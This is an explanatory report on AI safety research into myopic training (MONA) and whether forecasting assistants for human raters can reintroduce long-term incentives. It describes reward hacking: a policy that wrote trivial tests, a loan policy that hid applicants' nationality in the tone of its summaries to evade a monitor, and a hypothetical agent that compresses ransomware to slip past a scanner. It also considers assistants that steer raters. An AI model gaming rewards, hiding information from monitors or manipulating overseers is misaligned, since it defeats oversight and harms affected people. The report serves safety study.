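# Can AI assistants that help human raters pass long-term incentives to short-sightedly trained models?

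## What is myopic training, and why do raters need AI help with it?

Myopic training is a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward for each step doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. AI safety researchers study it because it removes one reason for a model to misbehave. The model gets no extra reward for a step that only sets up a later exploit. But a human rater then has to judge at every step whether the model is heading somewhere useful. This is hard for people on difficult tasks, so AI laboratories have begun to give raters AI assistants.

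In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy acts and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make well-rewarded behavior more likely. Most tasks worth automating take several steps, and a step ends when the policy gets a reward or a response from its environment that it can react to. Some rewards come from automatic checks, and others come from a person, the rater, whose judgment of a step becomes the reward for that step.

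### Rewarding the whole task or only the step

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with everything that follows it. In situation $s_i$ at step $i$, the best action $a_i$ is the one that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step of the task, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. In long tasks, most of the training signal comes from the second term, the expected later reward, because intermediate steps often give little or no reward. Because of this term, if some peculiar move at step 3 tends to raise the reward at step 30, training also reinforces that move, whether or not anybody understands the connection.

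Myopic training deletes the second term, which amounts to setting $\gamma$ to zero. The best action then maximizes $r(s_i,a_i)$ alone. Each later reward still trains the step that produced it, but doesn't influence earlier steps.

Taken literally, this would give a policy little reason to learn anything that needs preparation. A team at Google DeepMind worked out a remedy: Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, add a second reward that looks ahead. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the policy maximizes

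$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is whatever the task itself pays for the step and $r^A$ is the approval. Approval is the rater's estimate of how much the step helps the rest of the task, and the rater gives it before anyone knows how the task turned out. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told Daniel Filan in a 2025 interview for the podcast AXRP that $r^I$ will often be zero in the middle of a task. Nearly all the guidance there is approval.

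An important restriction is that the rater's approval of a step must not depend on observing what the step led to. If the rater lets the policy finish, looks at the final score and grades the first step accordingly, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning. Whether the rater may consult an assistant that forecasts the outcome is a harder question. Myopic training is otherwise easy to implement. After the policy has attempted a batch of tasks, the training code splits each attempt into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward and runs the usual update.

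### Single-step and multi-step reward hacks

All this is aimed at reward hacking, which is behavior that scores well but that the designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two forms. In a single-step reward hack, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot tells users what they already believe because users rate that highly. In a multi-step reward hack, the policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are both needed to earn the high total reward.

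One of their experiments shows the multi-step form clearly. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, whose main reward was the share of those tests it passed. An automated rater scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. When asked to sort a list, the policy from ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. Programs from ordinary training did badly on a separate set of proper tests. The myopic policy received the same kind of reward at each step, and its programs did better on the proper tests although they received less reward in training.

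Filan asked Lindner what stops a myopic policy from writing lazy tests if they earn as much reward as good ones at the first step. Lindner agreed that myopic training by itself would not discourage them. He thought the explanation was probably the automated rater, which was instructed to check correctness but also seemed to score fuller tests slightly higher. The team had not run a version that rewarded only correctness. So the good result relied on the rater's scoring being roughly sensible, and myopic training helped by keeping the second step's reward from outweighing those scores.

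MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the same coding task, a policy can write a program that recognizes each test input and prints the expected answer. Lindner said that this sometimes happened and that a penalty on long programs limited it. MONA rests on the assumption that single-step hacks are easier to catch than multi-step ones. A policy has fewer options in a single step. Over many steps, it can reach situations unfamiliar to any rater, and its early steps can corrupt the evidence the rater uses to judge later ones. Farquhar and colleagues call this a pragmatic argument. It holds only if designers keep each step small enough for someone to evaluate accurately.

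### The loan task

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the problem that AI help might cause, because the checking model cannot detect what has gone wrong. Farquhar and colleagues generated synthetic applications for a $5,000 loan, each listing the applicant's nationality, age, income, expenses, job and education. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. They then made the applicant Welsh in every application labelled "accept" and English in every one labelled "reject". As a result, cash flow matches the label 70% of the time and nationality matches it every time, so the reward favours decisions based on nationality even though the designers want it ignored.

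The policy handles each application in two steps. It first rewrites the application as a short list of relevant factors, without the nationality. Then it sees only its own rewrite and answers accept or reject. A second language model, with fixed weights, grades the rewrite from 0 to 10 on how much it mentions or hints at nationality, and the grade becomes a penalty of up to one point. The decision earns +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it does not. A policy that uses only cash flow can match the label 70% of the time, for an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on its decisions. An average much above that is a sign that the rewrite is conveying nationality.

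Under ordinary training, the score rose well past 0.4 while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002, because the policy had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, one applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary credited her with "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When only her nationality was changed to English, it said she had "very little disposable income" and that the margin called for careful consideration. In another case, the policy made a sound application look doubtful by emphasizing missing information, such as a credit history, which no application in the data contained. The myopic policy also avoided the monitor's penalty, but its summaries were more neutral and its score settled at about 0.4, roughly the best possible without using nationality.

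A high score alone does not prove that nationality caused the decisions, so the researchers changed the nationality on each application, kept the rest of the text and the correct label the same, and scored the policies again. A policy that relies on nationality should now get many applications wrong. The ordinarily trained policy's reward fell steeply, while the myopic policy's reward hardly changed. This pattern held across five training runs of each kind. The policies differed because in myopic training the reward for the decision never reached the rewriting step, so a summary that revealed nationality received no more reward than one that did not.

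In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's grade, so the policy earned reward for mentioning nationality. Under ordinary training, it still conveyed nationality through tone instead of stating it. The team suspects that the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a later reward can teach a policy to pass itself a hidden message, but weaker evidence that the monitor made the policy hide the message. The protection also depends on the source of the approval, since the policy hid the message again when the team graded summaries by the decisions of a frozen model. The loan task also covers only part of the arrangement this report asks about, because a language model stands in for the human rater of the myopic policy and no assistant gives advice.

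### Foresight has to come from the rater

Since later rewards cannot teach a myopic policy to plan, it must learn to do so from the rater's approval. Suppose the rater is an expert whose approval for a step equals the reward the expert would expect to collect by taking over after it. A policy that maximizes immediate reward plus approval, $r^I + r^A$, then picks the best next step on the assumption that the expert does the rest. By the policy improvement theorem, a policy that always acts this way earns at least as much on average as the expert. A myopic policy can therefore outperform its rater, which pure imitation cannot do. Farquhar and colleagues also show that approval from a perfect expert yields a perfect policy, but they describe the gain over an imperfect expert as one step of improvement. Training gives the policy no incentive to learn a plan whose value the rater cannot see, however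 good the plan is.

Their gridworld experiments fit this. In Camera Dropbox, a policy on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so a policy that blocks the camera first can collect the reward twice. Without any approval, the policy needed a longer planning horizon to manage the task at all, and a longer horizon makes blocking the camera worth learning. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval with estimates from trained classifiers. The best such run showed no hacking, but the policy did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. Some of that gap may be due to less training, since Heath's run lasted 1,536 steps and the original about a million. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a weak rater, but it does show that a policy can avoid the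 hack and still be of little use.

Researchers disagree about how much a human rater's limits would hurt performance on hard problems. The usual example is move 37, which Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which top players at first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think a myopic policy could hardly have learned it. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. He pointed out that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once it was on the board, and that some of the strange openings Go programs discovered make sense to a person who looks ten moves ahead. Lindner replied that a team of experts debating the move might well have approved it. He added that he often recognizes a student's research proposal as excellent even though he would never have come up with it.

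If that is right, judging is easier than inventing, and raters can train policies well beyond their own ability. But the rater who approves move 37 in that exchange has time, colleagues and the means to look ahead, and nobody can assemble an expert panel for each of the millions of steps in a training run. An AI model can provide some of that help for less money. Raters also need help with single-step hacks, because myopic training leaves those entirely to the rater's judgment. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people supervise AI work they cannot fully check alone.

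### What the help looks like

An assistant is an AI model that advises the rater, whether by criticism, search, forecast or argument. In an early experiment at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of texts up to a few thousand words long. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight criticisms from a language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Unassisted raters found flaws in 54% of the model-written summaries, and assisted raters found flaws in 78%. With assistance, the average grade dropped from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

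To test whether help improved the quality of criticism as well as the quantity, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Raters found the flaw 27% of the time without AI help and 45% of the time with it. The people who wrote the summaries judged about the same share of criticisms to be valid, 73% without help and 71% with it. Raters relied on the model, though, and edited only 15.3% of the criticisms they adopted from it.

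The assistant's training in this experiment was harmless because it learned to criticize by imitating criticisms that people had written, and its training used no later results. However, the same model had also written the summaries it criticized. Larger models were better at criticizing their own work, but Saunders and colleagues said they did not know whether this would still hold if both the answers and the criticisms were trained with reinforcement learning.

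More recent work shows that AI help can make raters more accurate but can also mislead them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people check the factual accuracy of sentences from the company's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the raters. People did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, and the researchers tested different kinds of help on those sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict gave no significant gain overall. Raters who saw them did very well when the assistant was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

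The benefit did not last, either. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, showing them evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. None of this involved training a policy, but it bears on how an assistant's judgment influences a rater's. Any trouble with a myopic policy would have to begin there, because when a rater adopts a verdict without checking it, that verdict becomes the reward.

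AI review is already routine in software. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that an AI reviewer examines every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and that programmers alter their code after 52.7% of its comments. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. These comments go to working programmers, not to raters grading a policy, and OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate from the automated checks that supply reward in training. Yet the reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model given different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs of the model learning to game its own checks but have no clean way to measure it. Their best proxy is how often a comment leads to a fix, which is 46% of the time on changes written entirely by the AI and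 53% on changes written by people. They find this reassuring, but warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

So far, developers have mostly pursued AI help and myopic training separately. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say that Google DeepMind's oversight research aims mainly to strengthen the overseer. Most of that effort goes into still unpublished work on debate, where AI models argue against each other to inform a judge. They present MONA as the alternative, which removes the incentive for multi-step hacks even where the overseer would miss them. But a myopic policy is only as far-sighted as its rater, so anyone who wants a capable myopic policy has good reason to give the rater an AI assistant.

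The assistant's developers may have rewarded it for how tasks turned out, which makes it an outcome-trained assistant, or they may update it in the same training run as the policy. For example, such an assistant might have learned on the loan task that a gloomy summary of certain applications tends to precede a correct decision, and so recommend the gloomy summary to the rater as the more careful one. If the rater sees nothing wrong and approves, the policy learns a step because of its effect on a later score, for reasons the rater doesn't understand, even though the policy's own training never rewarded it for anything after that step. This report calls that leakage. No published experiment appears to have combined a human rater, an AI assistant and a myopic policy to test for leakage, so the evidence has to come from studies of the parts. Do assistants that help raters bring back the long-term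 incentive that myopic training removed? If so, by what routes, and is it enough to train the assistant separately or freeze its weights?

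## How could long-term pressure reach a policy that is rewarded only for its next step?

Long-term pressure could reach the policy through the rater's approval. A myopic policy learns to do whatever the rater scores highly now. If those scores start to track the task's final result, the policy learns to take steps that lead to good final results, with no change to its own training. A person can rarely predict final results well enough for this to happen, but an assistant model trained on thousands of finished tasks might.

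### What a forecast does to a short-sighted policy

Suppose developers train an assistant to predict the final score of a task from the current situation $s$ and a proposed step $a$. If the training goes well, its predictions approach the action-value function, or Q-function:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{final outcome} \mid \text{the policy takes step } a \text{ in situation } s\right]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize $Q$, and myopic training was meant to prevent this. If the rater uses $Q$ as the approval score, the policy still only compares the steps open to it and learns to take the one with the highest score. But that score already includes everything that is likely to follow, so the policy ends up choosing as a long-term planner would.

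Farquhar and colleagues show an exact version of this, in which approval from a perfect expert yields a perfect policy. Such approval makes the policy maximize immediate reward plus the best obtainable later reward. This is the Bellman optimality condition, which any optimal long-run policy satisfies.

The proof holds for any task reward, including a badly specified one. In Camera Dropbox, the measured reward is +1 for every box in the hole, while the researchers' intended reward is +1 for the first box and −1 for each further one. They computed approval from the best policy for the intended reward, and the myopic policy behaved well. If they had used the best policy for the measured reward, their theorem implies that the myopic policy would have learned to block the camera. Filan told Lindner more generally that if the approval is the Q-function of the actual reward, the result is ordinary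 reinforcement learning.

Heath's learned approval avoided this problem because he trained one classifier to predict intended behavior and another to predict hacking, and used the difference as the approval. This method requires labels for what counts as hacking. An assistant that forecasts only the score has no hacking prediction to subtract, so the absence of hacking in Heath's runs is weak evidence about such an assistant.

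Real forecasts contain errors, and a short-sighted learner is sensitive to them. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (2018) analyzes learners that rely on a "cost-to-go oracle", which estimates the cost still to come. With a perfect oracle, a learner needs to look only one step ahead. If the oracle is off by $\epsilon$, a one-step learner can fall short of the optimum by on the order of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ is a hundred times the error. A mediocre assistant would therefore produce a policy that is mediocre at raising the measured score. But the policy can still learn any exploit whose payoff the assistant predicts correctly.

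Forecasters of this kind already exist for mathematics and similar problems, under the name of process reward models. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of step $t$ as

$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_{\leq t})$$

where $x$ is the problem and $s_{\leq t}$ is the solution so far. The model scores each step without access to the later ones, but it learns to do so from sampled continuations of partial solutions. Other process reward models estimate whether the step itself is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) takes that approach and notes in a footnote that the same name also covers value functions. The difference matters to anyone choosing an assistant for raters. A rater can in principle check a claim that a step is correct by reading the step, whereas a forecast of success gives credit to any feature of the step that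 tends to precede success. Neither paper studies advice to human raters.

### A worked example

We can extend the earlier loan task by adding a human rater and an assistant. The rater scores the policy's summary. The assistant receives the application and the summary, and forecasts how often the decision will match the label. The rater's scores are invented. The forecasts are the shares of labels that the policy can match using cash flow alone and using nationality.

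Without help, the rater gives a plain summary 0.8. A slanted summary, gloomy for English applicants and upbeat for Welsh ones, gets 0.6 because it reads a little oddly. The assistant forecasts scores of 0.7 for the plain summary and 1.0 for the slanted one. If the rater gives the assistant's view weight $w$ and their own view weight $1-w$, the approvals are

$$\text{plain: } 0.8(1-w) + 0.7w = 0.8 - 0.1w$$

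$$\text{slanted: } 0.6(1-w) + 1.0w = 0.6 + 0.4w$$

The slanted summary scores higher than the plain one once $w$ exceeds 0.4. At a weight of 0.3, the plain summary scores 0.77 and the slanted one 0.72. At 0.5, the plain summary scores 0.75 and the slanted one 0.80, so the policy learns to slant. In this calculation, the reward for the loan decision never reaches the summarizing step. The policy learns the slant entirely from the immediate scores of a rater who, when unaided, preferred plain summaries.

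In general, the policy learns the slant when

$$w > \frac{d}{d+f}$$

where $d$ is the rater's own margin in favour of the plain summary and $f$ is the assistant's margin in favour of the slanted one. The units affect the answer. In the task's own reward units the forecasts would be 0.4 and 1.0, and the threshold would drop to 0.25.

The rater's margin matters more. Lindner expects myopic training to work largely because the first steps of a hack tend to look odd to people, who then score them a little lower. The invented margin of 0.2 represents that drop in score. If the rater were as insensitive to tone as the monitor in the original experiment, the margin would be at most 0.002, and a weight of 0.7% on the assistant's forecasts would be enough to teach the policy to slant.

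The weight is a simplification, since real raters don't average two numbers. It represents how far the advice moves them and will vary from case to case. It was evidently well above zero for the raters in Jain and colleagues' study who were misled by wrong AI verdicts. An assistant can also have this effect without showing a forecast, if its praise for the slanted summary raises the rater's own 0.6.

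The assistant would have to learn the link between tone and score, but records of an unmodified model's decisions might be enough to teach it that tone affects them, without records of a policy that had already mastered the hack. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries from ordinary training to a frozen copy of the original model, they found signs that the policy's early slant worked largely by exploiting how that model already made decisions. The policy learned to read its own hints better than the frozen model could only later in training.

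### Why MONA's theorem does not rule this out

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a myopic agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The proof uses causal influence diagrams. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues developed these diagrams into a method for reading an agent's incentives off a graph. One node stands for the agent's decision, some for utility (what the agent is optimized for), and the rest for other features of the world. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second.

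An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if its influence on $X$, considered apart from everything else its decision affects, changes how much utility it can expect. Formally, every optimal policy must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{observations}]$$

where $U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if $X$ took the value it has under decision $d$, while the decision's other effects stayed as they were. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

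In a causal diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows lead from each step through every later state to every later reward. All those rewards count as utility, so the agent can have a reason to influence any of them. For a myopic agent, only the immediate reward and the approval count. Its step still affects later states, but no path leads from those states to anything that counts. This gives the theorem that the agent has a control incentive on the state its step directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on anything later.

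A forecasting assistant adds one node to this diagram, between the step and the approval. Results from past tasks shaped the assistant's forecasts, but no arrow runs from the later states of the current task to the approval, because the rater scores the step before those states exist. So the theorem still holds, and the policy has no incentive to control the eventual loan decision. It does have an incentive to control the forecast, because its step affects the forecast and the forecast affects its reward. The assistant also changes which steps score well, which the theorem does not restrict.

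Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that control incentives exclude side effects. Every optimal policy may push some variable in the same direction even though none of them gains anything from doing so. The slanted summary's effect on the loan decision is a side effect of this kind. If the designers replaced the decision step with one that ignored tone, slanting would no longer be rewarded under ordinary training. But the myopic policy would keep slanting for as long as the assistant forecast that slants succeed, which could be indefinitely unless the developers retrained the assistant on new results.

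Everitt and colleagues discuss a close parallel, a recommender system that earns reward for clicks and so has an incentive to change users' opinions, since some opinions make people click more. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, so that changing users' opinions no longer raises its reward. Farquhar and colleagues regard this design as a special case of MONA. The design requires the model to predict what the original user would click on, leaving out the effect of earlier posts on that user's opinions. One way to meet this requirement is to train the model on how many clicks each post would get if offered by itself. An assistant that forecasts final loan scores fails the equivalent requirement, because its forecast includes the effect of the summary's tone on the decision.

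The diagram does change if the approval uses real results. If the rater waits for the loan decision and scores the summary by whether the decision was right, an arrow runs from the decision to the approval, and the incentive to influence the decision returns. When Farquhar and colleagues graded summaries by a frozen model's decisions, the hidden message returned. This is direct evidence about approval based on results, but only indirect evidence about approval based on forecasts. Forecasts are probably a weaker source of pressure, because a forecaster rewards only the tricks it can already predict, whereas with real results a new trick is rewarded the first time it works.

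Even so, forecasts weaken one of the main arguments for myopic training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a myopic policy could still begin a multi-step hack if the first step happened to score well for some other reason. They consider this far less dangerous than deliberate optimization, because such coincidences should be rare. But with an outcome-trained assistant, the first step of a successful hack scores well because of where it leads. Lindner made the argument from coincidence in his interview with Filan, who objected that the rater might have approved the step precisely because it set up the hack. Lindner replied that the outcome reward is then "leaking into the approval feedback".

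The diagrams can't show how serious the problem is because, as Everitt and colleagues note, their method shows whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is. In the loan example, the strength depends on $w$ and the two margins, which need to be measured.

### How to tell leakage from useful foresight

Raters consult an assistant because they want foresight, so it can't be a fault in itself that the approval anticipates results. Nor does it help to ask whether the approval behaves like a value function, because every approval function is the Q-function of some reward. Given any approval $M(s,a)$, define

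$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. A policy that maximized $R$ over the long run would have $M$ as its Q-function. What matters is whether the approval reflects the rater's understanding of why a step helps, or a measured score whose causes the rater can't trace.

Suppose a rater gets two pieces of advice about a loan summary. One is to keep the applicant's expenses in, because whoever makes the decision won't see the original application. The other is to use a more cautious tone for this applicant. Both raise the forecast score. The first does so for the reason given, which the rater can check against the task's design. The second sounds prudent, but it raises the score because tone conveys the applicant's nationality. Leakage occurs if the policy learns the cautious tone because the rater approves of it.

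Filan described the dangerous case as one where the rater can tell that a step will lead to a high score but can't tell that the score will come about illegitimately. A rater who didn't foresee the high score would give the step no extra approval, and one who also foresaw the illegitimate means would disapprove. Lindner doubted that the dangerous case arises often for a person thinking alone, because that person would have to be very good at predicting the result without seeing how it comes about. He accepted that a prediction market could cause it.

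Lindner's doubt is reasonable for unaided raters, but much less so for raters with a forecasting assistant. A rater given a bare forecast knows the result but not how it would come about, which is the combination Lindner found hard to imagine in one person. An assistant that explained how the result would come about could instead lead the rater to disapprove. Whether help is dangerous therefore depends a good deal on whether the assistant gives the rater a conclusion or the facts behind it.

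Long-term incentives can leak to the policy even without an assistant. Filan gave the example of an AI that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue some target. The rater may approve because they correctly expect the target to be met, even if they have no idea how the company or program will meet it. Lindner agreed that such a rater has in effect given the outcome reward early.

A plausible explanation can also make raters feel that they understand while leaving out the fact that would have changed their minds. A stricter test is whether they would still approve after learning the facts on which the forecast depends. The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about how to train a model to report such facts. In its main example, a model predicts camera footage that looks good, although the model's internal information would reveal that somebody had tampered with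 the camera.

The loan task allows a simpler check because its designers know which fact to suspect. They could repeat the nationality swap from the original experiment and see whether the assistant now recommends a different tone. If it did, the applicant's finances could not fully explain the recommendation. On a real task, people may not know which fact to change.

This criterion also excludes some good steps. If a step is good for reasons the rater can't follow, and the policy learns it because an assistant forecast a high score, that is leakage, just as the slanted summary is. A designer who wants to prevent all leakage has to give up such steps, because the rater can't tell them from exploits.

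### The assistant as a channel and as an agent

The assistant doesn't need aims of its own for any of this to happen. In the loan example, it makes an accurate forecast and the rater acts on it, so information about outcomes enters the approval. Checking the assistant's accuracy would not help, because its forecast of 1.0 for the slanted summary is correct. Limiting the assistant to evidence that the rater can verify, or making it disclose what the forecast depends on, would help more.

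The assistant can also be a source of long-term pressure if developers reward it when the tasks it advised on turn out well. Its advice is then a decision to which the same graphical test applies. Arrows lead from the advice to the rater's approval, then to what the policy learns, then to the outcome of the task, and then to the assistant's reward. By this test, the assistant can have an incentive to influence both the rater and the policy. It might, for example, spread a plan across its advice on many separate steps, doing the long-term planning itself while the policy remains short-sighted. Farquhar and colleagues touch on this when they warn that an overseer who delegates to a stronger predictor takes on a principal-agent problem, in which the delegate's interests may differ from the overseer's. Whether assistants trained this way develop such aims is an empirical question.

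The remedies also differ. Accuracy checks help somewhat against an agent, because it may gain from making false forecasts. Limiting an agent to verifiable evidence is less reliable than limiting a channel, because an agent can still choose which evidence to show.

An assistant rewarded only for accurate forecasts can still become an agent in this sense. If its forecasts influence the tasks on which developers later score it, it can raise its score by steering those tasks towards results that are easy to predict. A forecaster trained only on old tasks in which it played no part cannot gain this way, but it can still be a channel for long-term incentives.

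## May the rater ask an assistant how things will turn out?

A rater can use honest forecasts fairly safely if they predict something the rater actually wants, or if the rater can see how the predicted result would come about. A forecast that gives only a flawed score meets neither condition, even if the assistant has no aims of its own and predicts as accurately as it can. MONA's developers have made conflicting statements about such forecasts. The best experiment supporting the use of these forecasts deals with a kind of misbehavior that MONA was never meant to prevent.

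### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six methods for producing the approval score, roughly from safest to least safe. The methods differ in how much the score depends on what the policy would actually achieve. Making the score depend more on this generally raises the measured reward, but it also gives training more opportunity to find strategies that nobody understands.

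The most cautious way to rate a step is for the rater to imagine finishing the task personally and approve the step only if it would help them do so. On the loan task, a rater who plans to compare income with expenses would want both figures in the summary but wouldn't need a gloomy tone. The rater will approve very few multi-step hacks this way, because they would have to be planning the hack too. But the policy gets no credit for starting a good plan that the rater couldn't complete.

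For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the rater to assume that the policy will carry on, and to judge the step without seeing what the policy does next. They used this kind of approval in their main experiments. It lets the rater reward a plan that they recognize as good but couldn't carry out. However, the rater can misjudge where a plan will lead. Filan (2025) asked Lindner about an example from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has criticized myopic training. In the example, an AI is writing a book, and the rater reads the first paragraph and pictures the finished work. They foresee that it will sell well but not that it will be propaganda for AI, so they approve the paragraph. Lindner agreed that a policy exploiting such mistakes could be optimal even under myopic training, but he thought training was much less likely to produce one, unless the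 model was already planning against its rater.

The rater can also delegate the prediction to a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, a team of researchers, or an AI assistant that forecasts results. The policy can then learn plans that only the predictor understands, including any hack that the predictor foresees but doesn't report.

The rater could also complete the task in an accurate simulator or the real environment and base approval on their score. Hacks that the rater would almost never complete would then get no approval. But a rater can complete a hack without realizing it. If a negative summary leads them to reject an English applicant, the decision matches the biased label and the summary gets approval. The policy learned to write such summaries when Farquhar and colleagues used a frozen model as the rater.

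If the policy itself completes the task in the simulator, its incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Using the simulator rules out only the exploits that depend on something missing from it. For example, if the simulated camera in Camera Dropbox could see through boxes, the policy would gain nothing by blocking it. Farquhar and colleagues remark that developers could just as well run ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator. The final option on their list bases approval on replaying the real task, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning and makes every multi-step hack possible again.

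Farquhar and colleagues leave measuring how safety changes along this list to future work. The order is only approximate, because delegation covers a wide range of predictors. A panel of experts who share the rater's blind spots is hardly more dangerous than the rater. But a perfect forecaster of the final score would be hardly safer than replaying the task, since its forecasts are the value function that ordinary reinforcement learning tries to learn. A rater who knows only that an assistant is a "more powerful predictor" therefore can't tell much about whether it is safe to consult.

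### What a market price leaves out

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Farquhar and colleagues consider such a market in the loan task. Traders may notice that the policy's summary hints at nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without noting that the designers never intended this. The rater then gives high approval because the forecast is high, and so rewards the hack without understanding it.

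Traders can make a forecast accurate without explaining what they know. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the loan decision matches the label, and the policy has learned to read its own hints about nationality. Traders who consider only cash flow will pay about $0.70, because cash flow gives the right answer 70% of the time. A trader who has spotted the hint knows that the contract is worth nearly $1, so she can make almost $0.30 on each one she buys at that price. If she has enough money, she can keep buying until the price approaches $1, even though everyone else has missed the hint. Explaining herself before she has finished buying would only raise the price she pays. Her profit comes from being right about the label, so she has no financial reason to tell the rater that the designers wanted nationality ignored.

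Nobody lies in this example, and the final price is an accurate forecast. The result of the loan decision determines what the traders earn, but the rater assigns the policy's reward before that result is observed. The designers have followed the rule that approval must not depend on observed results, yet they have still trained a policy to discriminate by nationality.

Lindner told Filan that a market might still work if all the traders thought like the rater, but might fail if some of them realized that the hack would be rewarded. The first condition is awkward because people consult a market to learn from traders who know more than they do, and they would choose an AI forecaster for the same reason.

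A forecast can also remove a protection that the rater didn't know they had. In another example from the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trained to make money by operating a computer. It discovers that it can send phishing emails containing ransomware, but a simple scanner of outgoing code catches them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a myopic policy would not learn this, even if the rater has never thought about compression, because compressed code looks no better to the rater than uncompressed code. But if the rater consults an accurate profit forecast, the compressed version will get a higher figure because it will get past the scanner, and a rater who trusts the figure will reward compression.

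Arun gives a related warning in *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal published by the AI safety group Redwood Research for getting good long-range forecasts from a model that cares only about rewards it will receive soon. To forecast a November election, developers would ask the model in August what it will predict in September about its own October forecast. They would reward each answer by comparing it with the next one, and check only the last against the election result. Arun thinks the answers would probably become much less reliable if developers then trained a policy to score well on them, because the policy could learn to tamper with whatever the developers measure. This is an argument, not an experimental result. A myopic policy has no incentive of its own to plan such tampering, but it would be rewarded for the first step if the model accurately forecast the tampered measurement.

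### Can the developers' statements be reconciled?

Farquhar and colleagues name prediction markets, tournaments and entire research projects as possible sources of approval. They say the main thing to avoid is the actual outcome of an agent acting in the world. When they announced the paper, they again listed prediction markets and large forecasting exercises as acceptable, and ruled out step rewards that developers work out backwards from results. About three months later, the team wrote that the rater cannot use a highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, to predict the future and then rate the outcome. They said doing so would reintroduce the incentive for multi-step hacks.

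Taken literally, these statements conflict. But the paper contains both the permission and the warning about nationality, so MONA's developers evidently thought the two were compatible. The permission follows from a rule about timing, which a market price can satisfy because it can exist before the result does. The later statement is about understanding. The team described the point of MONA as limiting feedback from the future to paths that a trusted human can imagine and approve of, and a price doesn't show the rater any such path.

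The statements are compatible if what matters is how the rater uses the market. A rater judging a plan to build a warehouse might ask a market whether interest rates will rise. The policy can't influence interest rates, so using the answer can't reward it for a hack, and the rater still has to judge the plan. The problem arises when the market forecasts the score that the policy is trying to raise and the rater passes that forecast on as approval. On this reading, the original permission is much narrower than it sounds. The later statement also didn't settle how to choose a safe source of approval. Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that pulling the outcome reward forward was the key problem to avoid, and that he didn't think the team had a general answer.

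Designers could also change what the market predicts. For example, the contract could pay out only if an auditor endorsed the summary after swapping the applicant's nationality and running the decision again. A trader who had spotted the hint would now bet against the summary, the price would fall, and her knowledge would help the rater. But the forecast would be only as good as the audit, because if a summary could fool the auditor, a skilled trader would predict that too, and the price would rise again.

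### The case for showing raters the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, take nearly the opposite view from MONA's developers. They think the danger lies in asking people to predict consequences, because an AI can influence their predictions. For example, a shopping chatbot that exaggerates will please customers who don't yet know what the product is really like. They propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, which shows evaluators a simulated consequence before asking for their rating.

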